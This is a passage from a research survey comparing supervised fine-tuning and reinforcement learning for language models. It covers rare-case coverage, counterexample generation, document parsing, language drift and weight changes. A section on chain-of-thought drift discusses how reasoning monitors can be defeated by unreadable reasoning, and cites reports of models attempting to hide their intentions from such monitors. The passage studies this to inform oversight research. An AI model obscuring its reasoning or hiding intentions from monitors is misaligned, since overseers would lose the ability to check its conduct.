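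Average reward can rise even as the model becomes less likely to produce the best action. Suppose eight rollouts for one emergency patient include one that starts emergency treatment (reward 0.83), three that admit the patient (0.17) and four that send the patient home (−0.66). The mean is −0.16, so admission counts as better than average. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the emergency rollout scores +0.99 and each admission +0.33. The three admissions together therefore receive about the same credit as the emergency rollout, though emergency treatment is far better. If the model comes to always admit the patient, the average reward rises from −0.16 to 0.17, but the chance that at least one of twelve rollouts starts emergency treatment falls from 80% to zero.

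Murphy and Saenz suspect that RL similarly reinforced an easier strategy close to the right one in their runs. RL can therefore favor a different answer even when the right one appears in the sampled group.

Murphy and Saenz ran each repair only once, and a support of 0.14 means two patients out of 14. They did not try outcome-only GRPO on this model or vary the share of missing examples in small steps. All the results come from one 4-billion-parameter model, synthetic patients and hand-chosen scores that no clinical expert has validated. The results show that RL can fail in these ways, but not how often it does.

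### When RL sees few examples of a category

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, varied how often each area appeared in RL training. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on 4,000 prompts from four areas: film reviews, mathematics, factual questions and school science. One mixture was balanced, and each of the others took 75% of its prompts from one area and about 8% from each of the rest. The table gives accuracy in percent. The 8% column averages accuracy over the three mixtures in which the area was scarce.

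| Test | 8% of prompts | 25% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 88.7 | 89.6 | 90.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 56.1 | 57.9 | 59.0 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 23.1 | 23.8 | 24.4 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 14.0 | 14.9 | 16.6 |
| ARC (school science) | 46.2 | 47.4 | 48.3 |

Accuracy in an area rose with its share of the prompts on every test, but scarce areas scored only 0.7 to 1.8 points lower than with the balanced mixture. These areas were far from rare, since 8% of the data is more than 300 prompts. The experiment shows that GRPO depends on the mix of prompts, but not that SFT depends on it less, because Zhou and colleagues compared their method only with the base model and other forms of GRPO.

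Their remedy multiplies the reward for each prompt by log(1 + 1/p), where p is the area's share of the data. A prompt from an area with 8.3% of the data gets about three times the weight of one from an area with 75%. Weighting by 1/p would make the ratio nine, but it gave lower average accuracy on all three models compared. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, accuracy averaged over the skewed mixtures rose from 46.2% to 47.8%. The method also favors difficult prompts and drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the gain may not come from the weights for scarce areas.

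Medical imaging has a similar imbalance, because some types of scan are much scarcer than others. *QoQ-Med* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides each GRPO score by the square root of the number of questions from that type of scan in the batch, and by the average reward for those questions. If a batch has 100 chest X-rays and four mammograms with equal average rewards, each mammogram question gets five times the weight of an X-ray question. A second adjustment does the same for clusters of questions with similar rewards. The paper reports that this method raised macro-F1, a score that counts rare and common diagnoses equally, by as much as 43% relative to GRPO and similar methods. If weighting alone can produce this gain, models trained with ordinary GRPO could have learned a good deal more about the scarce categories.

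Weights cannot help if the reward is wrong for the rare category. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), a study of harmful memes, reports results for each class after a round of GRPO on 2,000 unlabeled memes per dataset. Because there were no labels, the reward was based on the majority vote among the model's own answers. On Arabic propaganda memes, the gains were concentrated in the minority classes, while the majority class fell by 0.8 points. On a set of hateful memes, the share of harmless memes the model recognized rose from 87.5% to 92.2%, but the share of hateful ones fell from 72.9% to 64.4%. The combined score, macro-F1, fell by only one point. A majority vote can reinforce the model's existing mistakes, so this is weaker evidence about RL with correct labels.

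### Counterexamples to false theorems

In the clinical study, SFT mostly covered the rare cases and RL reduced that coverage. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite when they trained models to disprove false mathematical statements (*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*).

Zouak and colleagues made each false statement by removing one condition from a true theorem. For example, every continuous function on a closed, bounded interval is bounded. Without the word "closed" the statement is false, and 1/x between 0 and 1 is a counterexample. The model writes its counterexample as a line of Python, and a program checks whether it meets the remaining conditions and violates the conclusion. They trained Qwen3-4B by SFT on 1,000 counterexamples and then by GRPO on about 3,500 other false statements.

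Every statement in training was false. To see how this affected the model's handling of true statements, they also tested it on 347 true theorems, for which the right response was to give no counterexample. The table shows the share of correct responses in the main run. The last column shows results for the same true theorems when the model was explicitly asked whether each was true or false.

| Model | False statements disproved | True theorems recognized | Recognized when asked directly |
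|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| SFT | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| SFT, then RL with partial credit | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| SFT, then RL without partial credit | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.84 |

SFT taught the model to produce something that looked like a counterexample whether or not one existed. When asked directly, the model called 70% of the true theorems false. The score was 0.00 in all four training runs, and a Gemma model showed the same collapse. RL without partial credit reversed the collapse, with an average score of 0.66 over the four runs.

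The reward explains much of the difference between the two RL models. Under partial credit, a wrong counterexample that meets all the remaining conditions earns 0.35, while answering "none" earns −0.20, so guessing is always the better choice. Without partial credit, breaking the conclusion earns 1, an unreadable answer earns −1, and both "none" and other wrong answers earn 0. Answering "none" then has a higher expected reward than guessing whenever the guess is more likely to be unreadable than successful. The model trained without partial credit learned to answer "none" on hard false statements, where that is a mistake, and this generalized to true theorems, where it is correct.

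This may be why RL could fill a gap here but not in the clinical study when every emergency example was removed. "None" was a useful answer to many training prompts, so RL could reinforce it without any true theorems in the training data. Emergency treatment is rewarded only when the patient has an emergency, and the model had stopped trying it.

The result is stronger evidence against SFT on one-sided examples than against SFT in general. Adding true theorems to the supervised data might have prevented the collapse, but Zouak and colleagues deliberately did not test this because it would have changed the training data. Part of RL's lead over the base model may also come from finishing more answers. When asked directly, the base model ran out of tokens before giving a verdict on 62% of the theorems.

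RL also helped in the area with the least training data. Real analysis made up 6.7% of the RL prompts, and the model's success rate there doubled from 0.23 to 0.46 when graded without partial credit. But the test had only 13 such problems, so the model went from solving three to six.

### Complex tables and formulas

Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) also credit RL with the difficult cases in document parsing, which turns a page image into structured text. In *Dissecting Post-Training*, they found that SFT made almost no difference when a model converted PDFs to Markdown, a simple text format, and was especially weak on complex tables and formulas. RL brought substantial gains. They conclude that SFT mainly teaches a table's layout, while RL makes the cell contents more accurate.

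This holds even though the SFT loss pushes hardest on the tokens the model gives the lowest probability, because a page contains many more predictable tokens than uncertain ones. Suppose a table has 990 formatting tokens, each with probability 0.99, and ten digits, each with probability 0.5. SFT's gradient on each token's score is 1 − p, so the formatting tokens contribute 9.9 in total and the digits 5.0. About two-thirds of the total gradient therefore comes from formatting, though the model has only a 0.1% chance of getting all ten digits right. A reward for the accuracy of the finished table would depend almost entirely on the digits.

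Other document systems do not show the same weakness in SFT. In the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), SFT produced large gains over the pretrained model and RL added smaller ones. For the smaller of its two models, RL raised the score on olmOCR-Bench, a parsing test, from 85.5 to 86.0. The *Logics-Parsing Technical Report* (2025) also describes a strong SFT model, and RL on a small set of deliberately chosen hard pages improved it on 12 of 14 measures. The *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a division closer to the common claim, with SFT on a broad mixture of documents for coverage and RL for hard pages.

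Complex tables are hard cases but not necessarily rare ones, and none of these results separates difficulty from rarity. Even for hard cases, the pattern varies. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, a study of models that reason about images, found that SFT on long solutions improved performance on difficult questions but lowered it on simple ones.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

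The clinical study and the mathematics study differ in their rewards, their supervised data and whether the right answer to the neglected cases was useful elsewhere. A decisive experiment would vary these factors one at a time. Murphy and Saenz propose part of this experiment: varying the number of high-risk examples in the SFT data while keeping the SFT model's overall quality about the same. Each resulting model would then go through the same RL.

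That design would still lack a supervised comparison. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) offers a template for one, comparing GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is SFT on the model's own correct answers. Both methods used the same prompts and automatic check, and the hypotheses were recorded before training began. On a synthetic counting task, GRPO scored 10.9 points higher than the fine-tuning on a curated set of prompts, and repeating the fine-tuning for three rounds closed only about 30% of that gap. The same comparison on simulated patients could show whether RL itself harms the rare group or any training on the model's own successes would.

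Two more training runs would help locate the cause. One would give emergencies more weight in RL, and the other would add a few expert examples of emergencies to the SFT data. If the extra weight were enough to protect high-risk patients, the cause would be averaging over common cases. If only the expert examples worked, the model was probably not producing the right response often enough for RL to reinforce it.

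The test would need far more high-risk patients than existing tests have. If the true success rate is 50%, the standard error is 13 percentage points with 14 patients and 2.5 with 400. A simulator can generate 400 emergencies as easily as 14. Several training runs per condition would show how much of the remaining variation comes from chance in training. The main measure should be the single-attempt success rate on high-risk patients, with support reported beside it, because the two moved in opposite directions in the repair experiment.

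## Which outputs drift, and under which method

Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT moves a model further from its starting point than RL does. Sullivan and Koller (2026) argue in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that RL permits unlimited drift while SFT does not. They use "drift" to mean how far a model's outputs have moved from human language, rather than from the starting model, and they focus on the reasoning the model writes before its answer (its chain of thought). Developers monitor this reasoning for signs of what a model intends to do, so unreadable reasoning is a safety concern.

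### A reward that ignores the reasoning

In RLVR, the automatic check often covers only the final answer. One of Sullivan and Koller's examples is a word problem about a man who adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer, who charges $100 but offers a 30% discount. An SFT model calculated the discount and gave the cost as $70. An RL model called the $100 "the total cost of the dog", then also arrived at $70. Both answers would earn the full reward. In SFT on worked solutions, by contrast, every token of the reasoning contributes to the loss, so putting probability on odd wording instead of the example's wording raises the loss.

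Sullivan and Koller define a policy's drift as KL(human ‖ policy), averaged over prompts, where both distributions cover the reasoning and the answer together. Nobody can write down the human distribution, so they treat it as unknown but fixed in their proofs. They model an RL run as any sequence of checkpoints whose expected reward never falls, and an SFT run as any sequence whose loss on the distribution the examples are drawn from never rises. They then prove three theorems.

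**Drift under RL can grow without limit.** For example, a policy could always give the right answer, but only after the reasoning that people would be least likely to write. If we mix the starting model with this policy and steadily increase the policy's share, expected reward never falls, so the sequence counts as an RL run. As the share increases, the probability of all other reasoning shrinks toward zero. Cutting that probability to a millionth of its original value adds about 13.8 (the natural logarithm of a million) to the drift, and further cuts increase it without limit.

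**Drift under SFT has a finite limit.** If the examples are drawn from human language, the SFT loss equals the drift plus a constant, so drift cannot rise unless the loss does. For other examples, such as records of software calls, the limit depends on how far the examples are from human language and how far the starting model is from the examples. Both distances are fixed before training begins.

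**Any limit on drift lowers the best achievable reward.** The policy with the highest reward always gives the most likely correct answer. It gives zero probability to other answers that people sometimes give, so its drift is infinite. Mixing a little of this policy into the best policy within a finite limit raises the reward. Since no policy within the limit can have a higher reward than the best one, the mixture must exceed the limit.

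From the third theorem, Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers may be unable to keep reasoning easy to monitor without giving up performance.

### What the theorems leave open

The first theorem shows that RL permits drift, not that it causes it, since nothing in the reward favors the strange reasoning in the proof. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that an SFT run may drift more than an RL run on the same task. The contrast also depends on what the training signal covers. The first theorem doesn't apply if the reward grades the reasoning, and the second doesn't apply to SFT on answers without reasoning.

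The first theorem covers RL without a KL penalty. With a penalty and rewards between 0 and 1, the ideal policy that Lambert derives can lower any response's probability by at most a factor of exp(1/β). Its drift can therefore exceed the reference model's by at most 1/β, which is 2 for β = 0.5 and 20 for β = 0.05. Recipes without a penalty have no such limit.

The SFT limit is finite but may be too large to matter. It grows with the largest ratio of a complete response's probability in human language to its probability in the example distribution. If each token of a 100-token solution is twice as likely in human language as in the example distribution, the ratio for that solution is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The theorem also assumes that the loss on held-out examples never rises, but it eventually rose in Khan and colleagues' SFT run.

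The direction of the KL divergence is a more serious difficulty. Suppose people solve a problem in ten equally common, readable ways and write nonsense once in a billion attempts. The table compares two policies.

| Policy | KL(human ‖ policy) | KL(policy ‖ human) |
|---|---|---|
| One readable solution 99.1% of the time, each of the others 0.1% | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Nonsense half the time, each readable solution 5% | 0.7 | 9.7 |

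By Sullivan and Koller's measure, the policy that is always readable has drifted more than five times as far as the one that writes nonsense half the time. Measuring in the opposite direction gives the ranking a reader would expect. RL often concentrates a model on a few solutions, as it did in the Countdown experiments, and their measure would count that as language drift even if every solution were in perfect English.

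The third theorem has the same weakness. Suppose people get a problem wrong 10% of the time, and a model reasons exactly as they do but makes fewer mistakes in its final answers. If the model's error rate is 1%, the drift is 0.14, and if it is 0.01%, the drift is 0.60. Drift grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero, even though the wording of its reasoning never changes.

Sullivan and Koller accept that the answers alone can produce the drift. They reply that if a model kept the usual human reasoning on a problem most people fail, but answered correctly, its words must have changed meaning, because the usual reasoning leads to a wrong answer. That is true if the model keeps the usual reasoning, but if a few people solve the problem, the model could instead learn to write their solutions every time. This would also count as large drift, and the output would be entirely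 readable. Sullivan and Koller have not tested their theorem in experiments, although they note that discouraging language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero reduced its performance.

### Guessing the answer from an unfinished solution

Sullivan and Koller measured readability more directly. They trained three base models (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) on the word problems in GSM8K. After searching for good settings, they trained each model five times with SFT on worked solutions and five times with *DAPO*'s version of GRPO. They compared the best checkpoints from each method, and also checkpoints with similar accuracy.

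To test readability, they cut each solution off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three small instruction-tuned models then predicted the final answer from the fragment without seeing the question. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. The last two columns of the table show RL's readability minus SFT's, measured as the area under the curve across the cut-off points, so the values are not percentage-point differences. Negative values mean the RL model's reasoning was harder to follow.

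| Model | Base accuracy, last answer | Base accuracy, first answer | After RL | After SFT | Readability gap, best checkpoints | Readability gap, similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.32 | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The base models have two accuracy scores because they did not stop after answering. They wrote further questions and answered those too, but the reward depended only on the last answer. The two scores count different problems, so adding them shows that Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems. Sullivan and Koller estimate that about two-thirds of its gain from RL came from learning to stop. Llama's combined score was only 8% and Gemma's 3%, so they had to learn more of the task. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect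 of discovering new behavior. When a task is new to the model and the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, RL may produce new ways of writing along with new ways of solving problems.

The results fit this explanation, but three models are not enough to establish it. Qwen differs from the other two in pretraining and size as well as initial skill. It also gained 18 points beyond its combined base score, more than Llama (15) or Gemma (9), so it may have learned something new. Gemma found the task hardest but drifted less than Llama. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to a shortage of correct answers, which leaves GRPO with little to learn from. That is plausible, but the hypothesis then predicts little drift on both easy and very hard tasks, and the experiment has too few models to test that pattern.

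Low accuracy also doesn't show that a task is new in the sense the hypothesis requires. Sullivan and Koller did not report pass@k for the base models, and they searched over group sizes of 64 and 128. If Llama solved a problem 8% of the time, a group of 64 rollouts would contain at least one correct solution 99.5% of the time. RL may therefore have reinforced solutions that Llama already produced occasionally.

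The result also depends on the reader. The three readers may have seen solutions like GSM8K's in training, which would make the SFT models' style easier for them to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), one of the studies the test is based on, points out that earlier work defines legibility inconsistently. Some researchers ask people whether reasoning is understandable, while others test whether a weaker model can use it to reject bad responses. The two methods may give different results, since models can sometimes read compressed text that people cannot.

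In a second test, the readers were models from the other four runs of the same method. RL-trained Llama and Gemma models read each other's reasoning less well than SFT-trained ones did, by 0.17 and 0.09 at the best checkpoints. For Qwen, the RL-trained models did better by 0.56. Sullivan and Koller infer that each RL run of Llama and Gemma drifted in its own direction, so even a model with the same training might be a poor monitor. But this test changes the writer and the reader together, so RL may instead have made Llama and Gemma worse readers. Having RL models read SFT solutions, and the reverse, would separate the two effects.

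Sullivan and Koller also checked whether the models used their reasoning. When they replaced a solution with one of similar length written for another question, the probability of the original answer fell in every model. The drift was mild. For example, one RL-trained Llama model wrote that Siobhan has two fewer jewels than Aaron, "which is 2 - 25 = 23". The subtraction is backward, but a person can easily tell what it means.

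### Nonsense that the reward tolerates

Drift can be more extreme when something in training encourages it. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a project from the fall 2025 cohort of the SPAR research program, used GRPO on small Qwen models that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Several runs on GSM8K kept or improved their accuracy while filling their reasoning with stray code and words from other languages. These runs used a small bonus for unpredictable output and a sampling temperature of 1.5, which makes a model pick unlikely tokens more often. At a temperature of 1.3 or without the bonus, the nonsense almost disappeared.

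On Big-Math, a larger collection of problems, a temperature of 1.5 was enough to cause drift without the bonus. After about 64,000 problems, the model wrote some nonsense even at an ordinary temperature of 1. The researchers also reversed the KL penalty to reward distance from the starting model. With this change, the model often solved the problem in clear language and then added hundreds of meaningless symbols.

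These runs illustrate the first theorem. A reward for correct answers did not remove the nonsense, though the nonsense appeared mostly under unusual settings. In nearly all cases, the steps needed to reach the answer remained readable, so the models had not developed a private language for mathematics. Trying to make a model compress its reasoning by favoring responses of exactly 50 tokens did not produce one either. The model eventually stopped doing useful calculations and guessed.

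Unreadable reasoning can also come from a fault in how a model is hosted. Jose (2025), which Sullivan and Koller cite as evidence of drift in leading models, reported that 29.4% of DeepSeek-R1's responses to hard science questions scored above 7 for illegibility. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no response scored above 5. The model also answered more questions correctly. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least readable, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. Jose replied that bad hosting had contaminated his results and that some of his paper's conclusions were unsupported, but he still thought that models made some use of illegible reasoning.

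### Near the base model, far from human language

The findings about drift concern different distances, so they conflict less than they seem to. The table compares these distances. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the same in both directions and can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69).

| Study | Reference point | Part of the output | Measure | Novelty of the task | Which method drifts more |
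|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Base model | Whole output on the new task | KL(base ‖ policy) | Not varied | SFT |
| Sullivan and Koller, theorems | Human language | Reasoning and answer | KL(human ‖ policy) | Any | RL has no limit |
| Sullivan and Koller, experiment | Three instruction-tuned readers | Unfinished reasoning | Agreement between guesses and the model's answer | High for Llama and Gemma, lower for Qwen | RL for Llama and Gemma; little difference for Qwen |
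| Qwen Pilot Team | Base model | Each next token in the trained model's answers | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Not varied | SFT |

Whether SFT or RL drifts more can depend on what the drift is measured from. Suppose a base model writes 30% of its solutions in a conventional style and 70% in a clumsy one, while people write 95% conventionally. SFT on human solutions could bring the model to 95% conventional, while RL that rewards both styles equally might leave it at 20%. SFT would then have drifted further from the base model (a KL divergence of 1.50 nats, against 0.03 for RL), but RL would be further from human solutions (1.34 nats, against zero for SFT).

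Sullivan and Koller did not measure how far their models moved from the base, but their accuracy figures give a minimum. If we treat those figures as sampling probabilities, KL(policy ‖ base) must be at least 0.80 for Qwen, whose rewarded accuracy rose from 0.20 to 0.79, and at least 0.38 for Llama, whose accuracy rose from 0.02 to 0.23. Qwen needed the larger change, yet RL left its reasoning about as readable as SFT did. Much of the change was learning to stop, which needn't alter the reasoning.

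RL may change a model's predictions for only a small share of tokens. The Qwen Pilot Team compared the next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B before and after training, at each position in the trained model's answers to competition mathematics problems. After training with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, the divergence between the two was near zero at more than 83% of positions. With SimpleRL, a more restrictive GRPO recipe, it was near zero at over 98%. SFT changed many more positions, and its changes were spread throughout the answer, while RL's were largest near the beginning.

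Inserting a small share of the RL model's token choices into the base model's answers progressively recovered RL's gains in accuracy, and inserting a similarly small share of base choices into RL answers erased them. At the positions that changed most, RL mainly shifted probability among tokens the base model already considered likely. This is evidence that RL did not teach the model to use a new set of tokens, at least in this model and subject. KL divergence adds up along an answer, however, so the total can be high even if the divergence is low at most positions. For example, twenty positions with a KL divergence of 0.5 each contribute 10 to the total.

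### What developers report about newer models

Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026 that the reasoning of some newer models had become harder to read or monitor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon and clipped phrasing. On rare occasions, passages were almost completely illegible. Anthropic also found more illegible reasoning in Claude Sonnet 5 than in other recent models, most of it heavily compressed, according to an excerpt in *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

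None of these statements identifies RL as the cause. Comparing releases could not isolate the effect of RL, because the models may also differ in their pretraining and supervised examples. Anthropic also asked another Claude model to review its assessment. That model wrote that Anthropic had expected some of the declines as side effects of decisions meant to improve other aspects of Mythos 5, but the model did not specify which declines or decisions.

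A model's reasoning can also become harder to read but easier to monitor. Mythos 5's reasoning was harder to read, but Anthropic found the model generally worse than the earlier Claude Mythos Preview at hiding its intentions from a monitor that reads the reasoning.

### Measuring both distances in the same models

A better test would train one base model by SFT and by RL on the same problems, match the results for accuracy, and measure each model's distance from both the base model and human language. For the second distance, researchers could sample reasoning from the trained model and average

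ln π(reasoning | prompt) − ln h(reasoning | prompt),

where h is a fixed model trained only on text written by people. This estimates KL(policy ‖ human), the direction that heavily penalizes nonsense, although the estimate is only as good as h. Scoring the reasoning separately from the answer would keep higher accuracy, or learning to stop, from counting as language drift.

Researchers could compare the two methods on Sullivan and Koller's measure. The unknown entropy of human language is the same for both, so the difference in drift equals the difference in loss on new solutions written by people. However, SFT on human solutions would have an advantage because it trains directly on that kind of loss.

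Researchers could test the role of novelty by grouping problems by how often the base model solves them in several hundred attempts, then training separate copies of the model on those it solves often and those it solves rarely. Using copies of the same model would keep differences between Llama, Gemma and Qwen from affecting the comparison. Another copy, trained by SFT on the model's own correct solutions, would show whether drift requires RL or can arise whenever a model learns from its own unedited reasoning.

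People should read some of the reasoning alongside the question, using a sample large enough to include rare failures. If 1% of responses contain an illegible passage, the chance of a sample containing none is 37% with 100 responses and less than 1% with 500. For the largest models, developers could apply the same test to checkpoints saved just before and just after RL to see whether the change occurred during RL.

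## What the two methods change inside the network

Comparing weight changes is another way to tell whether SFT and RL models differ because of the method or because of the training answers. If two models learned from the same answers and reached the same accuracy, but their weights changed differently, the method would be the likely cause. Researchers have found large differences in how SFT and RL change the weights, but mostly in models that learned from different answers.

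To compare weight changes, researchers subtract the weights before training from those after it. They can then count the share of weights that changed, measure the size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared differences), or find its rank, which is the number of independent directions in which a weight matrix changed. A change can be small by one measure and large by another. For example, a change to only the diagonal of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix alters 0.1% of its weights but can have the full rank of 1,000, while adding the same number to every weight alters all of them but produces a change of rank 1. Researchers can also undo part of a change and see how much accuracy falls.

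### The share of weights that change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after each training stage. RL left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The RL group includes direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods, which can learn from stored answers. In the four models that trained on their own samples, 68.5% to 86% of the weights were unchanged. RL's changes were spread across nearly all the weight matrices. In the four models tested for rank, the changes averaged over 99% of the maximum rank, so they were not limited to a few directions.

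The number of weights counted as changed depends on what qualifies as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001, so a weight of 0.0005 could change by 2% and still count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted every change in the stored value and found that RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. The lowest RL figures came from two ProRL models, which had unusually long RL training.

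### Rounding and the learning rate

Most models compute in BF16, a number format that keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. During training, the software usually keeps a more precise copy of each weight in FP32 and rounds it to BF16 whenever the model runs. For a weight of 0.02, neighboring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for RL, the standard optimizer, Adam, moves a weight by roughly 0.000003 per step. A weight that starts exactly on a BF16 value would need about 20 steps in the same direction before its rounded value changed, or two or three steps at ten times that learning rate.

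Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, observed this effect in five models with up to 7 billion parameters. About 99% of the BF16 weights stayed the same from one RL step to the next, although about 99% had a non-zero gradient. This counts against the suggestion by Mukherjee and colleagues that training never touches most of the weights.

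RL's small share of changed weights is largely a result of rounding. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured the weights of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model under five RL setups and found that the share of unchanged weights was high in low-precision formats but low in FP32. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, Shenfeld and colleagues also found that it disappeared when they trained entirely in FP32.

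Rounding affects SFT too, so it can explain the gap between the methods only if something else differs, perhaps the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky note that RL typically uses lower learning rates than SFT, and their GRPO runs became unstable above about 0.000005. A high learning rate could cause both widespread weight changes and forgetting without one causing the other. Joshi and colleagues removed much of SFT's forgetting partly by lowering its learning rate.

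### Where the changes occur

Zhu and colleagues argue that RL tends to change particular weights, and that rounding reveals this bias rather than causing it. They compared five RL models that started from the same network but used different data and algorithms. Of the weights that changed in either of two runs, 55% to 60% changed in both, depending on the type of matrix, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. They then scrambled the weights of some layers without changing what the network computed, and the overlap in those layers fell to the chance level.

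Rounding could also explain some of this. BF16 values are closer together near zero, so the same small steps will change the stored values of small weights in every run. Consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues found that the changed weights were disproportionately small. Scrambling a layer can also alter which positions hold small weights. A better estimate of chance would compare weights of similar size.

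Other evidence comes from how the weight matrices stretch their inputs, rather than from how many weights changed. A weight matrix stretches its input along certain directions, and its singular values measure how much it stretches in each. RL barely changed the largest singular values or their directions, while SFT changed both considerably more. One comparison used two models that were each trained from Qwen3-14B-Base and had similar mathematics scores, so a difference in mathematical skill can't easily explain the result, though the source of the training answers still might.

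Mukherjee and colleagues tested more directly how the training answers affect the number of weights that change. The table shows the share of weights that stayed the same and whether the training answers resembled what the model would already write.

| Training | Familiar answers? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | Yes | 91.2% |
| The same, with repeated sampling | Yes | 69.4% |
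| Ordinary SFT | No | 6.8% |
| DPO, Llama model | Yes | 81.4% |
| DPO, Zephyr model | No | 7.7% |

SFT could therefore leave most weights unchanged, and DPO could change nearly all of them. By contrast, a KL penalty made little difference to GRPO, which left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. The data is therefore the more likely explanation, though the rows also differ in their models and training settings.

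### Removing part of an update

In another experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues recorded which weights changed during training, then returned to the starting model and trained only those weights. With an RL method called PRIME, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark was 72.2%, compared with 69.8% when all weights could change.

In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models by SFT and RL with the same learning rate and amount of data, then reset a random half of the weights to their original values. Average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks fell from 35.5% to 29.9% for RL, but only from 29.3% to 28.4% for SFT. Resetting a tenth of the weights slightly improved the SFT model. In a second test, they discarded a random half of the gradient at every training step, which lowered accuracy by 4.2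 points for RL and 0.7 for SFT.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that SFT makes redundant changes while RL makes few unnecessary ones. But SFT's changes were much larger in every layer, and their size alone could produce this result. Suppose a model will choose the right token if training raises that token's score by at least 1, and that SFT raises it by 5 and RL by 1.2. If removing half the weight changes halves these gains, SFT's gain of 2.5 is still enough, but RL's gain of 0.6 is too small. An RL run that made equally large changes might be just as robust to the removal.

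Both methods used the same learning rate, so it doesn't explain why SFT changed the weights more. The training answers are a likely explanation. In the main experiments, the 7-billion-parameter SFT model wrote 10,166 tokens per answer on average, while the RL model wrote 653. The two models had learned very different ways of answering, so large differences in their weights are unsurprising.

### Freezing weights that matter to RL

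Yuan and colleagues used these findings to design MIFO, a method that alternates between RL and SFT while limiting how much SFT can overwrite. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Train with GRPO and collect the questions that the model rarely answers correctly. Pair each with a correct solution from a person or a stronger model.
2. Measure how much each block of weights, such as one layer's matrix, changed during RL. Combine this with a running record from earlier cycles and freeze the blocks that changed most.
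3. Train the other blocks by SFT on the collected solutions, using only the tokens about which the model is most uncertain.
4. Unfreeze everything and return to RL.

The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks and one general reasoning benchmark for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 32.6 | 48.9 |
| RL | 33.0 | 45.5 |
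| SFT, then RL | 33.5 | 49.3 |
| Alternating RL and SFT, without freezing | 34.0 | 50.6 |
| MIFO | 40.0 | 54.3 |

Among the competing methods, LUFFY scored highest with the smaller model, at 38.4, and SRFT with the larger one, at 54.1. MIFO beat SRFT by 0.2 points, which is too small a lead to matter much, but it used only 1.5% as much SFT data and 20.4% as much RL data.

Freezing accounts for only part of MIFO's advantage. With the smaller model, adding freezing to plain alternation raised the score from 34.0 to 38.4. Training only on uncertain tokens alone raised it to 39.2, and combining the two raised it to 40.0. Both techniques limit how much SFT can change the model, which may be why their benefits overlap. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen blocks would show whether it matters that the frozen weights are the ones RL changed most.

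### Changes in how a model represents concepts

Weights determine a network's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes an input. *Capsule Lens* tracks how training changes the activations for particular concepts, such as mentions of minutes in word problems. For each concept, it fits a cone-shaped region around the activations of 50 examples. The region's axis is their average direction, and its span is the largest cosine distance between any example and the axis. It also records the lengths of the shortest and longest activations.

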